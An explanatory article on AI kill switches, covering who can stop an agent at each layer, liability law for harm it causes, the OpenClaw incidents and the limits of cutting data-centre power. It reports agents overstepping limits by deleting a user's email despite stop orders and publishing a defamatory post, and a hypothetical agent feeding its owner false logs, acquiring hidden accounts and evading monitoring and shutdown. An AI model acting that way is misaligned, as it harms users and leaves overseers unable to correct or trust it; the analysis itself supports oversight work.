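# Cutting an AI system's power as an off switch, and who is legally responsible for what the system does

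## What an AI system runs on, who can stop it, and how the law assigns blame

An off switch for an AI system is any means of stopping it from running, such as a plug in a wall, a command that shuts down a server, a cancelled password, or a breaker at an electrical substation. Newspapers and draft laws often call this a "kill switch". The practical question is whether disconnecting an AI system from its electricity or its computers stops it. The legal question is who is responsible for the harm the system does, and whether it matters that somebody could have switched it off.

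The familiar remark "we can always unplug it" is both a claim about safety and a claim about blame. The first is that no machine can get far out of hand while people control its power supply. The second is that the machine acts only because someone left it on, so a person or a company remains to blame. The second claim depends on the first, because it is hard to fault anyone for not using a switch that would have failed. If no switch would have worked, attention shifts to whoever started the system without a working one.

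The idea of stopping an AI by cutting its power is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected people to feel humbled even so. Barack Obama joked to *Wired*, in an interview that MIT News says appeared online on 12 October 2016, that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quoted President Trump's version in September 2026: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." An undated 21st Century Tech blog post, *If You Fear Artificial Intelligence Taking Over the World*, argues that because humans can shut down the servers, people should worry about the companies that build AI and not the machines.

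How far the remark is true depends on where the system runs and what it has already done. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the argument assumes that people notice the danger in time, that it sits in equipment they can reach, and that stopping it does not create a worse hazard. These assumptions may well hold for a model on known servers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, told Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but a worldwide one would be close to impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as fairly simple while a system stays inside data centres and much harder once it has spread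 to personal computers.

### What a running model needs

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of suitable chips. The chips then carry out inference, in which they turn incoming text into numbers, repeatedly multiply those numbers by the weights, and produce new text one fragment at a time. If the electricity fails, the computation stops at once and the contents of working memory are lost. The file on disk survives, as do any copies elsewhere.

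Nearly all the electricity that the chips draw turns into heat, so a data centre has to cool them continuously. Without cooling, they slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. A network connection carries requests in and answers out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the places that could run a given system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have trained it.

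An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools and accounts, also needs a program to run the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes this program from the model itself. A model asked to send an email only produces a request to send one. The program sends the email, and it holds the email account and any other passwords and digital keys the job requires. It often runs on a different company's servers from the model.

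The program is ordinary software separate from the model, so whoever controls it can stop the system by revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces. A model's written refusal to shut down has an effect only if the program has permission to act on it.

### Who holds each switch

In November 2026, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, set out terms for discussing AI shutdowns. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes "intervention levels", which run from chips and buildings up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control of the switch and the ability to carry out a shutdown order. They need not have developed the technology or own it.

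A shutdown at each level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and someone who controls the hardware can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader shutdowns stop more unrelated activity. Anyone ordering a shutdown therefore has to identify the source of the problem, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who can carry out that measure, and how to reach them. Afterwards, they have to check whether it worked.

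Perez gives a list of six places where someone can halt a running agent, with the party that typically controls each.

| What someone stops | Who typically can | What may continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to a tool or service | The deployer, who put the agent to use | The program, which may retry or go through another tool |
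| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | The same program, if someone starts it elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The model provider | The program, with tool calls already under way |
| The chips | A chipmaker or a regulator | Chips already sold, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The electricity | A utility or data centre operator | Everything the agent has already done outside the machine |

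If a shop uses an AI agent to reorder stock, the model provider can stop answering the agent's requests. The agent will then make no new plans, but orders it has already sent to suppliers will stand. The shop can also cancel the agent's access to its purchasing account, which is quicker and affects nobody else. If the electricity company cuts power to the building where the model runs, it also cuts off every other customer the building serves, may destroy the logs that would show what went wrong, and does not stop deliveries already on their way.

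Colgan and colleagues set out a scale of responses that starts with monitoring and moves through revoking passwords, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre operator, and action by the companies that carry the site's internet traffic. Cutting mains power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and because on-site batteries and generators may keep the computers running anyway.

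Someone who can switch an AI system off may lack the authority or the desire to do it. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories sort some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly eighty percent, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but missing, the obstacle depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it, while with vehicles, robots and agents the technical means were mostly absent. Because language models made these judgements from incident reports, the contrast is probably more reliable than the exact percentage. Vermeer complained to Hall that companies have little incentive to use a switch, even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown loses them business.

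### How courts assign blame

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. AI systems do not have legal personhood, the status of holding rights and duties in one's own name, so a court can only order a human being or a company to pay. The rules differ by country. Those described below are the general pattern in the United States, England and other common-law countries, where judges have developed most of this law case by case.

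Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Suppose a landlord lets an AI agent run the boiler in a block of flats and ignores three overheating alarms, and a tenant is burned. The landlord owes tenants reasonable care over the heating, and breached that duty because a reasonable landlord would have turned the agent off at the first alarm. Causation depends on whether turning it off would have prevented the injury. If the boiler would have burst anyway, ignoring the alarms did not cause the burns, and the tenant would need to point to some earlier carelessness, such as letting an agent run the boiler with no manual cutoff.

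Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was excellent. Many legal systems apply a version of this rule to makers of defective products. For a strictly liable defendant, having a good off switch and using it promptly is no defence by itself, although a prompt stop may limit the damage and therefore the compensation owed. Carelessness can still matter in product cases, because courts often decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available. A system whose stop button does not work is an obvious candidate for being found defective.

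Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a courier runs a red light on a delivery and hits a pedestrian, the courier company pays, however well it trained and supervised its drivers. If the same driver had borrowed the van for a weekend trip, the company probably would not have to pay. Because an AI agent is not an employee, the rule does not apply to the agent's own actions, and lawyers who compare agents to staff are arguing by analogy. The employer can still be liable under the rule when a human employee carelessly sets an agent running on company business.

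The hardest rule for off switches concerns omissions, failures to act. In general a bystander has no legal duty to rescue anyone, even when rescue would be easy. Perez recounts a recent example. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the moving steps pulled his shirt tight around his throat. For more than twenty minutes people walked past a marked stop button without pressing it. A transit employee finally did, and McCluskey died ten days later. Under the general rule, none of the passers-by owed him a press of the button. (Some countries are stricter. Germany and France make it a crime to leave a person in danger when help would be easy and safe.)

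The general rule has exceptions. A person who created the danger must take reasonable steps to limit it, often even if they weren't at fault in creating it. For example, a lorry driver whose load slides onto the road has to warn the traffic behind. A person in charge of the place or machine that is doing the harm commonly has a duty too, which is why an escalator's operator can have a duty to act when its riders don't. Someone who has promised to keep watch may also be liable for failing to do so. An electricity company that could cut off a data centre but knows nothing of the software inside seems much like a passer-by at Davis station, whereas a company that launched an agent and kept the password to it seems like the lorry driver. Knowledge can also affect liability, since a duty to take reasonable care requires little of someone who had no reason to suspect anything.

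An off switch that anyone can reach can weaken a claim against the machine's owner. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, a 1997 Maryland case in which a department store escalator stopped abruptly and injured a customer. The court would not infer the store's negligence from the sudden stop alone, because the emergency buttons were within everyone's reach and anyone might have pressed one.

### Owning the machine, holding rights in the model, and controlling the system

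One person usually owns a car, has the right to use it and drives it, but with an AI system these roles can easily be split among different parties.

The owner of the chips and machines normally has the physical power to turn them off, but an owner who has leased them out may not know what they are running, and may break a contract by interrupting it. Legal rights in model weights rest mostly on trade secrecy and licence terms; whether copyright protects a file of numbers produced by an automatic process is unsettled. A developer can sue a customer who breaks the licence, but cannot stop the system unless the developer also runs the servers or a court order reaches someone who does. Control of the running system belongs to whoever can change its instructions, withdraw its passwords or end its program at that moment.

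Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which different parties control the model, the agent and the hardware. A developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. When the agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities, the developer cannot turn it off. The firm could, but it sees nothing wrong because the agent has been feeding it false logs.

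The same gap exists between countries. European officials have proposed ownership rules for cloud services because a provider subject to American law must obey American orders. But according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, software, models and updates, so changing the owner does not by itself change who can shut the service off.

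Liability generally depends more on control than on ownership, because the duty to take care attaches to people who could have acted. But courts and companies can mistake someone who controls a system only in name for someone who really controls it. Perez uses "liability sponge", a phrase M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang coined in a study of automated aviation, for a person whom an organisation places beside an automated system and who takes the blame without any effective way to intervene. An employee whose stop button has no effect on the servers is in that position. By contrast, someone who downloads a freely available model and runs it at home owns the chips, holds a licence to the weights and controls the program. The developer may keep rights on paper but has no way to switch the model off.

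## An agent running on a home computer

In February 2026 Summer Yue had to run to a Mac mini desktop computer to stop the AI agent on it from deleting her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, a free program that Peter Steinberger began in November 2025. It connects a language model to the user's computer and accounts, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

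After testing the agent on a test inbox for some weeks without trouble, Yue gave it her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, and every email the agent reads takes up some of that space. When the window fills, the program replaces older material with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given that instruction only in the chat. It would have been safer in OpenClaw's memory file, which compaction does not change.

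Yue posted a screenshot of what followed, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed on his blog. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue then ran to the Mac mini and forced the running programs to quit, without having to unplug it.

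Her messages failed because of how the program sorted them. According to Tom's Hardware, its built-in stop command was a plain "stop". The program ends the task itself when a message exactly matches a stop phrase, but passes other messages to the model as more text to consider, so Yue's orders probably reached the model as conversation. Version 2026.2.24, released just afterwards, looks like a response to her experience. In the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases, and gave "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation the program would now accept. A user in a hurry still has to use one of the listed phrases. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives a separate command for killing any background process the agent has started.

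Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails and Dataconomy at more than 200, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The figures in the hundreds fit best with a run that Yue interrupted partway. The commands in the screenshot sent messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for thirty days, so she may have been able to recover most of them.

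### Why stopping the computer was enough

OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains that an OpenClaw agent is spread over several places. The program, its settings, its passwords and its record of past conversations stay on the user's machine. The text of each request normally goes to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs the model in a data centre, but a user can install a model locally instead.

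Assuming Yue used a remote model, every deletion took a round trip. The model could only output a mail command, and the program on the Mac mini had to run it and send back the result before the next one. Once she killed the program, nothing could prompt the model for another step or carry one out. The model may have finished an answer already under way, but no program was left to receive it. The data centre kept serving its other customers, and nobody there needed to do anything.

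Unplugging the Mac mini would have had the same effect. Neither method could bring back an email, because the mailbox is on Google's servers, and once those servers accept a deletion request, it no longer depends on the computer that sent it. For the same reason, Yue could in principle have stopped the deletions from her phone by withdrawing the agent's access in her Google account settings, but running to the computer was probably quicker.

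A stopped agent may also start again. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes how the program behaved in late 2026, some months after Yue's accident. The program keeps a record of unfinished work, and at the next start it prompts the agent to check the current state and continue. This can happen after a crash as well as an orderly shutdown, so someone who pulls the plug and restarts the machine the next morning may find the agent resuming the same task. A setting keeps deliberately stopped work from resuming, but someone must have configured it beforehand. It is safer to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox before turning the machine back on.

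### An agent whose deployer nobody could find

Yue knew which machine to run to, but earlier the same month another OpenClaw agent attacked a man who did not know where it was running or who had started it.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted contributions from people. On 11 February the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It had researched him first, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), and Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims. The agent later posted an apology, but Willison found it still working on many other software projects and blogging about them.

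Shambaugh publicly asked the agent's operator to get in touch, offering anonymity, and in mid-February the operator came forward without giving a name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of its host hardware. The operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to open-source software, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published.

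The operator could have shut down the virtual machine at any time, about as easily as Yue killed her processes. Shambaugh could not, and for several days he did not know whom to ask. GitHub, which hosted the agent's code submissions and blog, could have closed the agent's account, but this would have taken down the post and left the agent running. A model provider could have refused the agent's requests, but the operator was rotating between several models and might have switched to another.

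The agent may have been less independent than it looked. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might produce such a post unaided, but he also noted that someone could easily prompt one to behave that way while staying in full control. If that happened here, the operator used the agent to attack Shambaugh under a false name.

### Who pays for the minutes after an alert

The AI Incident Database lists Yue both as a deployer of the agent and as someone it harmed, and she had no one else to sue. Liability becomes a practical question when the files belong to someone other than the deployer.

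In a hypothetical case, a freelance bookkeeper runs an agent on her home computer to sort a client's invoices. At 9:00 the agent starts permanently deleting them, ten a minute, and each one costs $20 to recreate. An alert reaches her phone at 9:05. She glances at it, carries on with a long call, and shuts the computer down at 9:40. By then the agent has deleted 400 invoices, which will cost $8,000 to recreate. A sensible person would have needed about five minutes to read the alert and get to the computer, so would have stopped the agent at about 9:10.

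| Period | Invoices lost | Cost | Carelessness the client would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 9:05, before the alert | 50 | $1,000 | In setting the agent up |
| 9:05 to 9:10, while a sensible person would be reacting | 50 | $1,000 | In setting the agent up, for example with no way to stop it by phone |
| 9:10 to 9:40, avoidable delay | 300 | $6,000 | In responding to the alert |

The client's case is easiest to make for the last period. Not switching the agent off is an omission, but the bookkeeper started the agent and had agreed to look after the records, so she cannot claim to be a bystander. She knew about the problem, had a working switch, and would have saved 300 invoices by using it promptly.

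For losses in the first ten minutes, the client has to rely on how the bookkeeper set the agent up. She may have given it permission to delete when it only needed permission to read, kept no copies, or tested it on only a handful of files. The publicity around Yue's accident helps the client, because a careful user should now know that an instruction typed into a chat can be lost. If the set-up was careless and caused the whole loss, the bookkeeper owes all $8,000, and her slowness after the alert does not increase that amount. The time of the alert therefore matters most when the deployer had been careful until then.

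How she spent the 35 minutes matters too. If she sent several stop messages that looked reasonable and then ran for the machine, as Yue did, a court might well decide that she responded properly. It could still ask why she hadn't learned the correct command before leaving the agent alone with someone else's records. A history of false alarms could help her by explaining why she ignored this one, but it could also count against her because it gave her a reason to fix the alerts.

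### Last clear chance

The client may have been careless too, for instance by switching off a backup service that would have saved every invoice. Under the old common-law rule of contributory negligence, a claimant who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Judges softened this rule with the doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless claimant recover if the defendant had a final opportunity to avoid the harm and failed to take it.

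The doctrine goes back to an English case of 1842. According to H2O's summary of *Davies v. Mann*, the claimant had illegally left his donkey fettered on a public highway, and the defendant drove a wagon into it at a "smartish" pace and killed it. A slower driver might have avoided the animal. The court let the claimant recover damages despite his own fault.

From 9:10 the bookkeeper is in much the same position as the wagon driver. She knows of the danger and can end it, while the client made his mistake earlier and may not know that anything is wrong. A court applying the doctrine would probably award him the full $6,000 for the avoidable delay. The doctrine would not help him recover the first $2,000, because the bookkeeper had no clear chance to prevent that loss before 9:10.

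Most American states have since moved to comparative negligence, under which a court divides the loss according to each side's share of the fault. California's Supreme Court made the change in 1975 in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (reproduced on SCOCAL, an online collection of the court's decisions). The state no longer applies last clear chance as a separate rule, according to Shouse Law's *What is the last clear chance doctrine*. If a California jury put 20 percent of the blame on the client for the missing backups, he would recover $4,800 of the $6,000. The alert would still matter, because jurors are likely to assign more blame to the person who knew what was happening. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, have kept contributory negligence and the last clear chance exception.

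The doctrine removed one defence, the claimant's own carelessness, and the claimant still had to show that the defendant had been negligent. This is much narrower than a general rule that whoever had the last opportunity to stop an AI system is liable for what it did.

### California's AB 316

California law bars the bookkeeper from arguing instead that the agent deleted the invoices of its own accord and against her instructions. The governor signed the bill, AB 316, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote it, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) and pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

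Under California law, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule applies to the company that trained the model, a programmer who adapted it, and the person who left it running at home.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 does not impose strict liability or require an off switch. A claimant still has to establish liability under another rule, most often the state's general negligence rule, which California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as existing law. The new section also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

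In a California court, the bookkeeper could therefore still argue that stopping the agent at 9:10 would have saved nothing if it had already sent the client's storage service a single command to delete the whole folder. She could say that nobody would have expected the program to drop her instruction. She could also try to shift part of the blame to the client for the missing backups, or to OpenClaw's developers for a stop command that was hard to use.

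The bookkeeper can't argue that the agent is to blame, but she can argue that she couldn't have foreseen what it did. The two arguments are hard to separate because both may rest on the same evidence that the agent did something surprising. That evidence may also hurt her defense, since a jury that hears how unpredictable agents are may decide that she should have watched hers more closely.

MJ Rathbun's operator would face the same difficulty if Shambaugh sued and Californian law applied. The operator says the agent published the post without anyone ordering or reading it, which comes close to what AB 316 forbids. The operator could still deny that a personal attack was foreseeable, or argue that much of the post was opinion, which defamation law generally protects. But Shambaugh would first need to identify the operator. American courts let a claimant sue an unidentified "John Doe" and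 seek an order for account records from a company such as GitHub, though they commonly require some evidence of a valid claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. An agent could write another post long before this process ended.

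## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Yue could have stopped her agent by unplugging the Mac mini, because it had no backup power and she was there to do it. A data centre normally has backup batteries and generators, and the company that owns it loses money whenever it stops. In an October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally have an escaped AI system's electricity cut to stop it.

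They use RAND's definition of "loss of control", in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This excludes ordinary malfunctions and a criminal using a model to break into hospitals. In both cases there is an owner whom the authorities can order to act.

### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least disruptive first.

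| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network voluntarily, or cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | The agent holds accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
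| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Companies that carry the site's traffic, internet exchanges, the data centre operator | One missed route leaves the system connected, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses compute abroad |

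The first two rungs already look weak. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to evade monitoring, and say that agents have acquired and used accounts unknown to their operators. Rung 5 faces legal as well as practical problems. The Communications Act, for example, lets a president close telephone and data lines only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one.

Cutting the power matters only when the earlier steps fail. The developer may be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The system may have turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

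This affects how much protection several safeguards provide together. If each of four safeguards fails one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all four fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. But if one AI system causes all the failures by deceiving the same few people, all four could fail together in close to one in ten.

### The middle range of danger

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most wanted for a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. For a less dangerous system, cancelling a password or calling the developer should be enough. In a civilisational emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If a system can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

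Their example is the mid-sized firm's hacking agent described earlier. It runs in a colocation data centre, a building whose operator rents space, power and cooling to many companies. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It adapts faster than the defenders.

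Cancelling passwords fails because the list is missing. The developer can't shut the agent down, and the firm has no reason to because the logs are falsified. That leaves the colocation operator, which could turn off the firm's machines but may not want to do that to a paying customer based only on a stranger's claim.

The middle range may be narrow, because the agent has to be capable enough to fool its owner for weeks but unable to move to other hardware. With a billing account and a steady income, it could presumably rent chips from another company. The main obstacle would be getting hold of the model's weights, a very large file, copying them out unnoticed and finding suitable hardware to run them. That obstacle may not last long, since OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

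### Finding the right building

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order can fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Cutting the power to an AI system requires knowing where it runs, and it may run in several places. As the first section explained, an agent's program and its model often run on different companies' servers. A large provider also often runs the same model in several data centres and sends each request to whichever has room, so cutting power to one of them might only slow the service down. Axios likewise says that very capable systems run across many computers and have "no single plug to pull".

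A firm that runs its own copy in rented space is easier to trace, but the electricity company still can't tell what the copy is doing. Its meter records only the building's total power use, not which tenant is using the power or for what. Investigators would have to work from network addresses, rental contracts and billing records, and then persuade the electricity company that they had the right site. If they were wrong, the company would cut off a building full of unrelated businesses while the agent kept running elsewhere.

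### What happens when grid power fails

Grid power normally reaches a data centre's servers through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches them to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. According to the *Incident Review* from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, data centres commonly use either large UPS units of two to five megawatts (MW) each or small ones of three or four kilowatts in every rack of servers.

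The batteries keep the servers running through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, which powers the servers for the short time a diesel engine takes to get up to speed.

A utility's breaker is on the grid side of the batteries and generators, so opening it starts the backup system, whereas opening a breaker on the server side stops the machines at once. Colocation operators generally have server-side breakers for each tenant's circuits, and many data centres have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that also disconnects the batteries. These switches belong to the data centre operator, and using one is rung 4 of the ladder. If the operator is willing to do that, nobody needs to call the electricity company.

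### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Both are probably among three such events that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, lists for northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 66 milliseconds or less. Many data centres count the voltage dips that such faults cause and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. Someone then has to reconnect the site to the grid by hand. The third dip came sixteen seconds after the first. According to NERC, about 1,500 MW of data centre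 demand left the grid during the disturbance, and about 1,260 MW of it did not return for hours.

A similar transfer followed on 17 February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The largest came at 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, when a cable pulled loose on another high-voltage line. Nearly 3,000 MW of demand moved to backup power in under half a minute. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused a second group of data centres to switch to their generators just over a minute later. Wharton (2026) puts the total at about 3,800 MW in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides for PJM's operating committee. The data centres were back on the grid within thirty minutes.

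These events are good evidence that the equipment works automatically on a very large scale, but weaker evidence about a deliberate shutdown. The utility's equipment disconnected no customers in 2024, and in all three cases the data centres' own controls made the switch, so the sites could return to the grid when they chose. A site that a utility had cut off on purpose could not do so, and would eventually run out of fuel. The longest of these episodes lasted hours, which is much too short to test what happens then.

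The events also show that when demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise across the network. In July 2026 PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. Disconnecting one ordinary data centre would have little effect on the grid, but disconnecting a cluster of very large ones would need planning with the grid operator.

### How long a 100 MW data centre could hold out

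Suppose a utility cuts off a data centre that draws 100 MW for its computers and cooling. The batteries can carry the full load for five minutes. The site also has fifty 2 MW generators, each with a 5,000-gallon tank, which burn 0.07 US gallons (about a quarter of a litre) of diesel per kilowatt-hour. These figures are round assumptions, and real sites vary widely.

To supply 100 megawatts for five minutes, the batteries have to hold 100 ÷ 12, or about 8.3, megawatt-hours. If none of the generators started, the site would lose power after those five minutes. Together, the generators burn 100,000 × 0.07 = 7,000 gallons of fuel an hour, so the 250,000 gallons in the tanks last just under 36 hours.

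The operator can stretch this by turning off less important machines and moving fuel between tanks.

| Load still running | Diesel burned per hour | Time until the tanks are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, the whole site | 7,000 gallons | About 36 hours |
| 50 MW, half the site | 3,500 gallons | About 3 days |
| 2 MW, one generator | 140 gallons | About 74 days |

An agent may need only a small part of the building, so an operator determined to keep it running could do so for weeks after every other customer had lost service. One 7,000-gallon tanker of fuel an hour would keep the whole site running indefinitely, so an order to cut the power would also need to stop fuel deliveries.

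In practice, some sites would fail sooner. Malik (2026) reported in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that rapid swings in AI chips' power use are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. But officials could not rely on such failures at the site they wanted to stop.

A growing number of developers plan to run data centres without the grid. By October 2026 they had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants, according to figures from the data firm Cleanview cited in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). That is more than PJM's total load on the morning of the 2026 event, although many proposed plants never get built. The electricity company cannot cut the power to such a site. Someone would have to shut down the turbines or close the gas pipeline, which different companies and regulators control.

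### Texas SB 6

In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 6*, usually called SB 6, which requires some large electricity users to be ready for disconnection to protect the grid. When supply falls so short that the whole network might collapse, the grid operator orders utilities to cut off some customers. This is called firm load shed. SB 6 requires utilities to have a procedure, and any equipment it needs, for curtailing customers on high-voltage transmission lines during such an emergency. The equipment must be in place before the customer connects. The rule covers only loads connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities.

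A separate rule applies earlier in a shortage to new or expanded sites above 75 MW, a threshold that the state's utility commission may lower. Their owners must tell the utility about on-site generators that can supply at least half the site's demand. Once the grid operator, ERCOT, has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility require these customers either to run their generators or to reduce their demand. A data centre can comply fully by starting its generators, without shutting down any of its AI systems.

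One of the first major tests of the law concerned a 260 MW AI data centre that Crusoe is developing beside a wind farm. In an order of 23 July 2026, the commission required the site to be able to shed its whole load within thirty minutes in a grid emergency, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when it can. Crusoe and the site's intended operator had called taking the entire site offline disproportionate. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Utility Dive, Chris Talley, co-founder of the firm GridTracker, wrote that the arrangement "now essentially requires full backup capacity". He later told the publication he meant enough to run the site off the grid for a meaningful period, and cautioned that this was an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule that makes data centres easier to disconnect also gives them a reason to buy equipment that would keep an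 AI system running after its grid power was cut.

SB 6 would be a poor off switch for other reasons too. ERCOT can use it only when electricity is short, so it could not cut off an escaped AI system when supply was adequate. ERCOT's engineers also have no particular means of judging whether software is dangerous. The hour's notice that lets a business close down in good order would also give an AI agent an hour to copy itself. The law is more useful for giving new sites a working disconnection procedure, agreed in advance, which a later law could extend to other purposes.

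Most grid regulation is meant to keep data centres connected. Engineers use the term "ride-through" for staying on the grid during a brief disturbance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, complained after the July 2026 event that data centres were "disconnecting too early". Texas regulators voted 5-0 to make ride-through compulsory, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, and sites that drop off during disturbances could be ordered to disconnect. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*, reported for the conservative magazine *The New American* that federal regulators had also rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden in a shortage.

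### Emergency powers over electricity

No American statute plainly allows an official to cut off a data centre because of what its software is doing. Some come close.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy issue temporary orders in wartime, or when a shortage or another cause has created an emergency. The orders can require companies to connect facilities and to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. An escaped AI system might count as an emergency from "other causes", though a court could read those words as covering only problems with the electricity supply. Using the section to cut off a data centre's power would be harder to justify, because every action it lists provides power to someone. The government would have to persuade a judge that authority to direct deliveries includes authority to forbid one.

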